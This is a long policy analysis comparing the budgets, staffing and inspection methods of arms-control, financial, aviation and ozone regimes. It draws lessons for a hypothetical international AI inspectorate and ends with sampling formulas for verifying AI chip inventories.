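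In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States did so on 22 June, according to a later IAEA report published by the Iranian site Tabnak (2026). The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA (2025) told its board that, by September, Iran had sent no accounting reports since the attacks began.

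Iran restored only some access, and only briefly. In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections, but Iran declared the agreement dead in November. By February 2026 it had let inspectors into the undamaged facilities at least once, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Iran told the Agency that month that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks.

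A second war began on 28 February. In a June statement carried by Mehr News Agency (2026), Grossi said the IAEA had stopped all field verification in Iran until a recent routine visit to the Bushehr power plant. In September he told the Agency's annual conference that this visit had been its only inspection in Iran in more than six months, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that inspectors returned to Bushehr later that month but had not entered any other facility by mid-November.

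Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains around 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but for well over a year it has not been able to establish where all this material is. It says it cannot rule out that Iran diverted some, though it has not said that Iran did. In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

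### What more money would have changed

Money was at most a secondary cause of these failures. In Iraq, inspectors had no routine right to search for undeclared work. North Korea refused them access to the sites they asked to see and later expelled them. In Iran, they faced concealment and then reduced legal access. Two wars followed, and the government would not let them back into most facilities.

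The IAEA spent years trying to settle questions about Syria's nuclear activities under the Assad government. After that government fell, its successor cooperated, and Grossi said in September 2026 that the questions had been resolved. He credited Syria's transparency, and there is no sign that a bigger inspection budget played a part.

This record could understate how much money matters, because it includes only the cases that somebody eventually discovered. If a state had diverted material unnoticed because the IAEA could not afford an extra visit or a better instrument, the case would not appear. The Agency relies heavily on donors for instruments, laboratory work and data analysis, so gaps in detection might open there.

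More access does not help an agency that lacks the staff to use it. An Additional Protocol allows an inspector to arrive with two hours' notice, but the IAEA has to employ the inspector and run the laboratory that examines the samples. If Iran reopened its damaged sites, inspectors would have to enter bombed buildings, find the enriched uranium and reconstruct more than a year of missing records. That would probably cost more than the routine inspections the IAEA budgeted for before the war.

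## Chemical weapons and nuclear tests: two other monitoring systems

The OPCW, whose inspectors check that states comply with the ban on chemical weapons, has a budget less than a fifth the size of the IAEA's regular budget. Its 193 member states approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). Most of the rest pays for administration and help for members, such as training emergency crews to deal with toxic chemicals.

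### How inspectors choose plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons but not every chemical used to make them, because many are also used to make medicines, pesticides or plastics. Members therefore declare the plants that handle such chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors visit some of those plants.

The convention lists the chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those it makes in bulk. Members also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The inspection counts below come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

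| Type of plant | Inspections in 2025 | How the OPCW chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | Regular visits to declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | A first visit, then more or fewer according to risk |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | Random draw, weighted by location and type of plant |
| Other organic chemicals | 130 | Random draw, weighted in a similar way |
| Total, in 39 countries | 200 | |

Plants are selected at random, so no manager can rule out a visit, but the odds are low. Roughly 4,000 plants in the "other" group are subject to inspection. At 130 visits a year, a typical plant would wait about 30 years for one.

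The convention also caps inspections of Schedule 3 and "other" plants in any one country at a combined three a year plus 5 per cent of the country's declared plants, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 plants therefore has no more than 2 per cent of them inspected each year. The cap limits the OPCW's workload, but it leaves coverage thinnest in the countries with the largest industries. A similar cap would work badly for an AI inspectorate, because so many of the big data centres are in the United States and China.

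The visits are fairly light too. A Schedule 3 or "other" plant gets at least five days' notice, and the inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors review the equipment and records. They took samples for analysis on only six missions in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. This may be because inspections deter cheating, or because cheats keep their work away from declared plants, as Iraq did with much of its nuclear programme.

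### What one inspection costs

The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Before the pandemic it normally carried out 241 a year, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The cost per inspection depends on which parts of the budget are included.

| Spending counted | Inspections counted | Cost per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2026 budget, €82.9 million | 210 industry | €395,000 |
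| Verification, 2026, €33.2 million | 210 industry | €158,000 |
| Verification, 2026, €33.2 million | 210 industry and about 30 others | €139,000 |
| Increase in verification spending for 2027, €0.96 million | 31 additional industry | €31,000 |

The other 30 are an estimated count of visits to places that hold or once held chemical weapons. In about a year, the OPCW made 14 visits to sites in China where Japan had abandoned weapons, four to an American destruction plant, and around a dozen elsewhere. The same verification budget funds these visits, so €139,000 is probably the fairest average. It excludes the headquarters administration that every inspection relies on.

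The €31,000 figure is an estimate of the cost of one more visit once the staff, laboratory and computer systems are in place. It rests on the assumption that nothing else in the verification budget changed between the two years, which is unlikely. Even so, the gap between €31,000 and €139,000 suggests that most of the money goes on maintaining the staff, laboratory and computer systems rather than on individual visits. An AI inspectorate would probably find its first hundred visits very expensive and the next hundred much cheaper, as long as it had enough inspectors to carry them out.

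This also helps explain why the OPCW's average cost is more than twice the IAEA's €57,000 per field verification. The IAEA spreads its fixed costs over nearly 3,000 verifications a year, while the OPCW spreads its own over about 240. The two bodies also count different things, since many of the IAEA's visits are repeat trips to the same facilities.

The OPCW had at least 53 inspectors in early 2026, based on attendance at a training course in the five months to March. If it spends 74 per cent of its verification budget on staff, at about €130,000 each, as the IAEA does with its own budget, it can employ about 190 people on verification. That includes analysts and managers, so the number of inspectors would be between 53 and 190. A 2025 vacancy notice on the recruitment site Impactpool listed a senior post in the inspectorate at about $10,501 a month, or $126,000 a year.

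Over those five months the inspectors spent a total of 984 days on training courses, or nearly 19 days for each person who took part. AI inspectors would probably need at least as much training, because the technology changes so quickly.

The OPCW also has to pay for its own security. After a violent group broke into its headquarters in 2021, it planned €6 million of further physical security work. It blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the five months to March 2026. An AI inspectorate that knew how companies trained their models would be an even more attractive target for hackers.

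Each government also has to pass laws requiring its companies to report. By November 2025, 131 members had comprehensive legislation and 62 had partial laws or none. Inspectors who choose plants from national declarations depend on these laws, however good their equipment is.

### The inspection nobody has requested

A single member state can trigger a challenge inspection, the OPCW's short-notice visit to a suspected violator. The executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment or papers unrelated to the accusation, but it has no right to refuse the visit.

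No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. The inspectorate nevertheless stays ready to carry one out.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have discouraged states from cheating, but governments also have good reasons not to request one. The request is a public accusation, the inspectors might find nothing, and the accused state could respond with a request of its own. Several governments said for years that Syria was hiding chemical weapons, yet none requested a challenge inspection, which is some evidence of reluctance. But they had less need of one there, because the OPCW already had special missions working in the country.

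The OPCW's staff can't open such cases themselves. When allegations of chemical attacks emerged from Sudan's civil war, the organisation's head told members that he had no authority to act on his own initiative. The agreement founding an AI inspectorate would have to specify who may trigger a short-notice visit. If that power belonged only to governments, the inspectorate might maintain an expensive emergency team that it never sent out.

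### Weapons declared and weapons hidden

The OPCW's greatest success is the destruction of the chemical weapons stockpiles that states declared. These came to 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student conference, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified that all of it was destroyed. The owners had said where the weapons were and agreed to destroy them, so inspectors mainly had to count the weapons and watch their destruction.

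The owners also reimburse the OPCW for these inspections. That income will be only about €248,000 in 2026, now that most of the work is over, but an AI regime could similarly charge the companies it inspects.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The declared weapons left the country or were destroyed under supervision, but chemical attacks continued. From 2014 the OPCW told its members that it could not confirm Syria's declaration. Its experts raised 26 problems with the declaration and had resolved only seven by March 2026.

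So the inspectors knew that the declaration was wrong, but they could not find the missing weapons while Bashar al-Assad was in power. After his government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened sites to inspectors and handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including types that Assad's forces had used in well-known attacks. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that Syria then declared another production facility and two more storage sites. By September inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, credited the discovery to the new government's documents and the access it gave, according to UN News'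 *Syria*.

Access was decisive, as it was in the nuclear cases, but money and logistics mattered too. In August 2025, experts from the former weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not travel there safely until late January. When they arrived, Syrian officials said the cylinders had been taken to a scrapyard a month earlier, where they were reportedly destroyed. The new government opened an investigation.

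More than 100 locations may have been involved in Syria's old chemical weapons programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them by March 2026. Visits can require mine clearance, guarded roads and medical evacuation plans, which Syria says it can't afford. The OPCW's regular budget for 2026 adds only €438,498 to a special fund for Syria, and members expect donors to pay for most of the work. The OPCW may have to pause that work because of a wider budget shortfall, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

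States don't have to accept routine inspections of some dangerous chemicals, including tear gas. They may keep tear gas for their police but may not use it in war, so the OPCW can't check in advance that it stays with the police. Laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected along the front line. An AI agreement that covered only training runs above a threshold would similarly leave smaller runs without routine inspection.

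### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the treaty, relies on a worldwide network of sensors. It plans to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about 300 of these are running.

More than half the stations are seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its waves reached different stations. They can usually tell it from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rocks sliding past each other. A second type of station detects sound waves in the oceans, and a third detects very low-pitched sound in the air. A fourth samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. All the stations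 send their data to a centre in Vienna.

The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton of TNT and took place when the network was only partly built. Proving that the explosions were nuclear was harder. Stations picked up radioactive xenon after the 2006 test and almost two months after the 2013 test, but found none after the 2009 test. A very small explosion, or one muffled by a large underground cavern, might escape detection.

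Building the network has cost roughly $1 billion. The CTBTO has a 2026 budget of $139.31 million and just over 300 staff, according to CTBTO's *The organization*. The budget works out to about $460,000 for each working station or laboratory, including the costs of the data centre and headquarters. It comes to about the same amount per employee, more than twice the IAEA's figure. Much of the money evidently goes on equipment and data links, although the host countries pay to maintain many of the smaller seismic stations.

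At the OPCW's average cost, $139 million would pay for about 800 inspections a year. Roughly two visits a day could not rule out a secret nuclear explosion somewhere on Earth. The nuclear-test sensors monitor the whole planet at once, and their cost hardly changes with the number of countries they cover, but governments had to pay most of the construction cost before they got full coverage.

They also have to keep paying, because stations stand on remote islands and in polar regions, and their instruments wear out. The CTBTO's budget for 2026 and 2027 has zero nominal growth, so it stays the same in cash terms while prices rise. The EU has said it is concerned about how this will affect the stations' upkeep.

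The test-ban treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, though those two have signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. In the meantime, a preparatory commission of 187 signatories runs the monitoring network (CTBTO, 2025). Governments can therefore build and fund monitoring long before they agree on a binding ban, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to develop AI verification early.

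Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can order an on-site inspection to settle whether a suspicious explosion was nuclear. The treaty provides for these inspections, and members have spent three decades preparing for them.

The sensors work because a nuclear explosion sends signals across borders. The network detected North Korea's tests even though North Korea never signed the treaty. A data centre emits no comparable signal to show what its chips are computing, so a sensor for that would have to sit inside the building, with the owner's permission. Inspectors would also have to return periodically to check for tampering. Sensors could still reduce the number of visits an AI inspectorate makes, but probably by much less than they do for nuclear tests.

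### A ban with almost no staff

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. Its support unit, part of the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, has about four staff. The convention's whole budget has been about $1.5–2 million a year, much of it for meetings. The unit helps organise the meetings and collects the reports that members are supposed to submit about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but it does not verify them.

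This looks like excellent value. CBW Events, which follows the convention's meetings, points out that biological weapons have not become as widespread over the past half-century as many commentators feared, and gives the convention part of the credit.

A ban without verification produces very little evidence about whether states are obeying it. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Other governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors. A programme of that size stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, so smaller ones may never have been discovered.

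It is also unclear how much the convention contributed to the restraint there has been. States might have avoided biological weapons without a treaty, because germs are hard to aim, they can infect the attacker's own population, and most people find their use repellent. Companies and armies expect to gain a great deal from advanced AI, so they would have much more reason to break a rule that nobody checked. The convention has lasted 50 years on almost no money, but that doesn't show that states complied with it.

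Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an agreement that would have created an inspectorate for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would endanger commercial and military secrets. AI companies could make the same objections.

In 2022 members set up a new working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The group was still meeting in 2026. Under its mandate, any report it adopts goes to the convention's next review conference, or to an earlier special conference if members request one, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

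## Regimes that rely on peer review, audits or payments instead of inspectors

Some international regimes enforce their rules with small central offices and hardly any inspectors. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, relies on governments to review one another. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits the national authorities that regulate airlines. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, pays poorer countries to comply. An AI regime could copy any of these, but only if it could put similar pressure on states. A regime with a cheap central office can still be expensive overall, because states and companies may be paying for most of the work.

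### Money laundering: governments review one another

FATF, which the G7 founded in 1989, now has 40 members, and nine regional bodies help apply its standards in more than 200 countries and territories. Those standards require governments, among other things, to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. *GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026) lists a staff of 86 and spending for 2025 that adds up to €15.4 million, less than a tenth of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification.

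FATF can be this small because governments lend it the reviewers. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure, which FATF calls a mutual evaluation. FATF's staff agree a timetable with the country at least six months before the visit. They pick about five experts volunteered by member governments, including specialists in law, finance and policing. The country sends the team its laws and other evidence, and the team then spends about ten working days there. After at least 27 weeks of drafting and argument, FATF's members discuss the report at a full meeting and decide its final wording.

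The reviewers' home governments normally pay their salaries, so FATF's accounts leave out much of the cost of this work, but it is probably not very expensive. FATF plans to review each country every six years, or about 33 countries a year. If each of the five experts spent three months on a review, governments would contribute about 42 person-years of work annually. At the IAEA's average of €130,000 per employee, that would cost €5.4 million a year. The reviewed countries also have to prepare, which could easily take more work than the review itself.

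Three times a year, FATF publishes the names of countries with serious weaknesses. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to reforms, and FATF monitors their progress. The "black list" is for the worst cases, which in June 2024 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but foreign banks may check payments from a listed country more closely, or stop handling payments for its banks, because the business has become riskier and takes more work.

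Economists disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui used data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and put the fall at 1.3–2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is $325–650 million a quarter. Inflows dropped abruptly when FATF published the list, which suggests that the listing itself caused some of the fall. Only 40–70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list.

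Listing probably does cost countries money, but these estimates of how much are shaky. Several earlier studies found little or no effect, and some of the missing money may have moved into informal channels that the statistics don't capture. Banks can also buy risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies, which are more informative than a list of countries.

The effect on laws is clearer. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Governments may pass such laws because they fear losing investment, even if the actual loss would be small. By mid-2024, 80 per cent of jurisdictions had the laws and institutions that the standards require, according to FATF (2025). In the preceding year, eight countries and territories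 completed their reforms and left the grey list, while five joined it. Namibia, one of the five, left in June 2026 (FATF, 2026).

Countries are much worse at enforcing the laws. Gómez Muñoz reports that 69 per cent of jurisdictions have major shortcomings in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing. Only 16 per cent are highly effective at applying the UN's financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Countries have also been slow to regulate new technology. FATF extended its rules to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, but by April 2025 only 40 of 138 jurisdictions were "largely compliant", according to Reuters' *Global financial crime watchdog calls for action on crypto risks* (2025). Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results don't show whether money laundering has fallen.

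FATF has had less success with its most powerful members. It checked how well members stop accountants, lawyers and estate agents from helping criminals, and seven members with more than half of the world's GDP scored below 50 per cent. The seven must include the United States and China, because no seven countries reach half of world GDP without both, and FATF has never grey-listed either country.

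An AI version of FATF would need to be able to deny violators something valuable, most obviously advanced chips. Belfield suggests restricting companies as well as countries, so that only developers that accept oversight could accumulate large numbers of chips. Chip makers and cloud computing companies would then check customers and turn some away, as banks do for FATF. This could work against smaller developers and countries that import their chips. But FATF's record gives little reason to think that a public list would restrain the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are. A review every six years would also be far too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

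### Civil aviation: audits of the regulators

ICAO has 193 member states and employs several hundred people. Its regular budget in the 2020s has been somewhat more than C$100 million a year. Safety audits account for only part of that, because the budget also covers the rest of ICAO's work, including standards for navigation, security and aircraft emissions.

The auditors examine a country's aviation authority rather than its airlines. The authority first answers several hundred questions about its laws, its licensing of pilots and airlines, its own inspections and how it investigates accidents. ICAO decides which countries to visit partly according to risk. A small team then checks the answers against documents and interviews officials. The result is a percentage score, which ICAO publishes:

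effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If the auditors find an immediate danger that the authority isn't dealing with, such as airlines it licensed without properly checking them, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and notify every member.

ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the penalties come from the countries where the airline wants to land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators against ICAO's standards since 1992. If a country's regulator falls short, airlines from that country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. The European Union is stricter, and since 2006 it has published a list of airlines that may not fly there, which sometimes includes every airline from a country.

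Thailand faced this pressure in 2015, when ICAO declared a significant safety concern, Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand responded by creating a new aviation authority and rechecking its airlines, with help from British experts. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Indonesia's ICAO score rose from below 50 per cent in 2014 to about 80 per cent in 2017.

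In both countries the regulator improved after airlines lost access to foreign markets. The number of crashes the audits have prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft and navigation have also become safer. A good score doesn't guarantee good decisions. The United States had a score of around 90 per cent when the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flawed flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. ICAO's auditors had assessed the American system for approving aircraft, but they don't check individual approvals.

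An AI regime could not audit national regulators this way until most countries had an AI regulator and agreed on what a competent one does. It would then have the same weakness as ICAO, since a country could score well and still approve a dangerous model. That seems more likely with AI than with aircraft, because regulators have decades of experience in testing aircraft.

The threat of losing access to markets is also weaker for AI. An airline can't serve a country without landing there, but a company can train a model at home and offer it to foreigners over the internet, or publish it for anyone to copy. The EU or the United States could still stop a company from selling to their businesses, which would hurt any developer that depends on foreign customers but wouldn't affect a government training a model for its own army.

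### The ozone layer: paying countries to comply

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Every UN member state has joined, and developing countries got later deadlines and a promise of funding.

The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. Richer countries contribute according to a fixed scale, and the fund pays developing countries the extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different gas. A committee with seven members from each group of countries approves the projects, and UN agencies and the World Bank help carry them out. Under its larger agreements, the fund pays in instalments that depend on evidence that the country has met its targets. In 1999, for instance, it agreed to pay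 China $150 million to close its CFC production over about a decade.

Donors have contributed more than $4.5 billion since 1991, and governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024–26. Almost all of the money goes to projects. The fund's secretariat in Montreal and the treaty's own secretariat in Nairobi together have only a few dozen staff.

Countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty originally set out to control. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. The fund was only partly responsible, because chemical companies had developed substitutes and the treaty restricted trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed outside it. But without the fund, many developing countries would have had little reason to join, since they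 had contributed little to the problem and would have had to pay for new equipment.

The treaty also has an outcome that outsiders can measure. CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, stays in the air for about 50 years on average. Scientists measure how much the atmosphere contains and calculate how much it should lose each year as sunlight breaks the gas down. They can then work out emissions:

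emissions = natural loss + change in the total amount

Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of a gas and should lose 2 per cent a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have replaced the other 60,000. Some of that will have leaked from old refrigerators and buildings, so scientists look for emissions that rise when they should be falling.

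In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners had also found Chinese foam makers that admitted using the gas. China closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back sharply.

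The episode shows how much good measurements can achieve without inspectors, but the violation went on for about five years before anyone reported it. There were too few stations to locate the rest of the increase, and none could identify a particular factory, so people had to visit the area to do that. Scientific agencies such as NASA pay for most of the measurements, so the treaty's budget excludes the cost of the instruments that detected its most serious known violation.

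Regulators would have much less to measure with AI than with CFCs, because nothing that escapes from a data centre shows what its chips are computing. Factories that gave up CFCs could also keep making refrigerators with another gas, whereas a company that gave up its most advanced AI models would have no equivalent product to sell.

Payments would work best for countries with little AI industry. A fund could pay for their regulators, or give these countries access to AI services if they refused to host unregulated data centres. It could not pay the leading developers enough to hold back. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, for comparison, has an average budget of about $320 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026.

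### Who pays the rest

The central budgets of these regimes are tiny compared with some of the costs that fall on others.

| Regime | Central budget | A cost that falls elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FATF | €15.4 million a year | Financial companies' work against financial crime: about $206 billion a year |
| ICAO | Somewhat over C$100 million a year | The FAA's safety regulation in the United States: more than $1.5 billion a year |
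| Montreal Protocol | $965 million over three years for its fund | Replacing ozone-depleting substances worldwide: about $235 billion from 1987 to 2060, in 1997 prices |

The figure for financial companies comes from a 2023 survey for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so benefits from a high estimate. The figure also includes work that banks would do without FATF, such as enforcing their own governments' sanctions. Even if FATF's standards accounted for only 1 per cent of the total, they would cost companies about $2 billion a year, more than 100 times FATF's budget.

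The FAA's spending is an even looser comparison, because the United States would regulate its airlines without ICAO. But it shows why ICAO's audits are cheap. National authorities employ the people who inspect aircraft and license pilots, and ICAO only has to check that the authorities do this properly. An AI agency could be just as cheap to run if countries already had capable AI regulators, but most would have to build them first.

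A regime can be worth a high total cost. The 1997 study for Environment Canada that estimated the cost at $235 billion put the benefits at $459 billion, mainly from less damage to fisheries, crops and materials. The benefits figure doesn't include the skin cancers that the treaty prevented.

An AI body with FATF's 86 employees could therefore be part of an expensive regime. If compliance took a thousandth of the four technology companies' planned investment for 2026, it would cost them more than 40 times FATF's budget. Governments would have little reason to keep that cost down, because only the cost of the 86 employees would appear in their own accounts.

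Poorer countries could also face costs out of proportion to any risk they pose, because they would have to write laws and train officials even if they had no advanced AI developers. Gómez Muñoz reports that FATF ran into this problem and changed its criteria to try to halve the number of countries with weak institutions it puts on its grey list. The Multilateral Fund deals with the problem by paying the countries' extra costs, which is the main reason its annual budget is almost 20 times FATF's. However, paying a factory's conversion costs from a central fund doesn't make the conversion more expensive.

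## Calculations of how many inspections AI chips would need

Another way to estimate the cost of an inspectorate is to start with what its inspectors would have to check. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) did this for AI chips by comparing a hypothetical AI inspectorate with the IAEA on three measures: inspections per year, items examined, and the output that sites lose while work stops. On each measure, he found that the burden for AI would be lower than for nuclear material or "roughly similar".

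Baker uses "roughly similar" to mean less than ten times as large. That is a loose standard, since ten times the IAEA's verification budget would be €1.7 billion a year. He calls the calculations back-of-the-envelope and says nobody should treat them as robust predictions. They are still useful because he gives his assumptions, so anyone can change one and recalculate.

### Which nuclear methods work on chips

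Baker imagines a treaty under which owners report the location of every cutting-edge AI chip, and each chip has a built-in mechanism for checking how it is used. Inspectors must then verify that few of these chips are running at undeclared sites and that few of the declared ones have been tampered with.

Many nuclear inspection methods would also work for AI chips. Data centre owners would submit inventories, as nuclear plants do. Inspectors would compare each building with its declared design to find secret rooms, count the chips in the server rooms, and watch the exits to stop staff from sneaking chips out during a visit. Cameras would monitor the site between visits. At chip factories, instruments could record how much each machine produces while inspectors at the gates check what leaves. Suppliers' sales records could reveal a secret factory.

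Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium. Plants can't measure their plutonium exactly, but each chip is a solid object with its own identifier, so an inspector can check whether it is in its rack. However, a chip can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its declared location, whereas a fuel assembly has to be removed from its reactor before its material can be made into a bomb.

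Krawec rates how feasible it would be to apply three IAEA tools to AI. The most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining it. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by companies a medium rating. She gives itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre a low rating, because only a central body with legal powers could demand them. Baker's method of checking chips depends on such lists.

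### The number of inspections

The IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections in 2019 and again in 2020. Baker cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres worldwide and assumes that far fewer contain cutting-edge AI chips. An agency that carried out as many inspections a year as the IAEA could visit each of 1,000 sites nearly three times a year, or each of 100 sites about every 13 days.

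Chip factories would add little to inspectors' workload. Baker notes that the prominent manufacturers each report fewer than 20 modern plants, and only some of those make advanced chips. He suggests that if the number of data centres grew too fast for inspectors, governments could license only a limited number of sites to hold large quantities of AI chips.

### How many chips to examine

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has secretly moved 1 per cent of its chips. If an inspector picks one chip at random from the company's inventory and asks to see it, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is still there. If the inspector picks 230 chips, the chance that all of them are there falls to about 10 per cent (0.99 to the power of 230). So 230 checks would catch the company with about 90 per cent probability, however many chips it owned.

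Baker uses a general version of this calculation, adapted from earlier work by the researcher Yonadav Shavit:

n = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

- n is the number of chips that inspectors examine in a year.
- F is the number of rounds of checks in a year.
- p is the detection probability, meaning the chance that a round of checks includes at least one chip involved in the violation.
- M is the number of chips that a serious violation requires.
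- N is the total number of chips from which inspectors draw their sample.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

When M is a tiny share of N, the formula simplifies to about 2.3 × N/M checks in each round for a 90 per cent detection probability, and about 4.6 × N/M for 99 per cent. Doubling the checks therefore cuts the chance of a miss from one in ten to one in a hundred.

Baker sets N at 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed when he wrote, and assumes that a serious violation would use between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. Google trained PaLM, a large language model it announced in 2022, on about 6,000 chips over two months. That equals 1,000 chips for a year, so Baker's smallest violation uses ten times as much chip time as PaLM. With one round a year and 90 per cent detection, the formula gives:

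M = 100,000: ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00004) ≈ 58,000 chips

M = 10,000: ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.000004) ≈ 580,000 chips

For comparison, he calculates that the IAEA verified 25,000 seals a year and examined about 140,000 other items, assuming inspectors checked an average of 250 items at each of 560 facilities. His range for AI is therefore about a third to three and a half times the IAEA's total of 165,000. The figure of 250 is a guess, though he thinks it is low. The work also differs, because an inspector can check many seals at a glance, while establishing that nobody has altered a chip could require removing it from its server and testing it.

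Baker then divides both numbers by world output, because he thinks a richer world can afford more inspections. If the number of chips doubled from 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to examine twice as many, but he argues that nobody could buy that many chips unless the world economy had also roughly doubled. Even at $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would cost $2.5 trillion, about as much as the world spends on research and development.

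### The same calculation with today's chips

About 20 million AI chips were in data centres in the summer of 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, cited in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues. Inspectors looking for 100,000 misused chips among that many would need only about 460 checks a round.

| Total chips | Chips misused | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
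|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 100,000 | 460 | 920 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 20 million | 800 | 58,000 | 115,000 |
| 200 million | 10,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 10,000 | 580,000 | 1.2 million |

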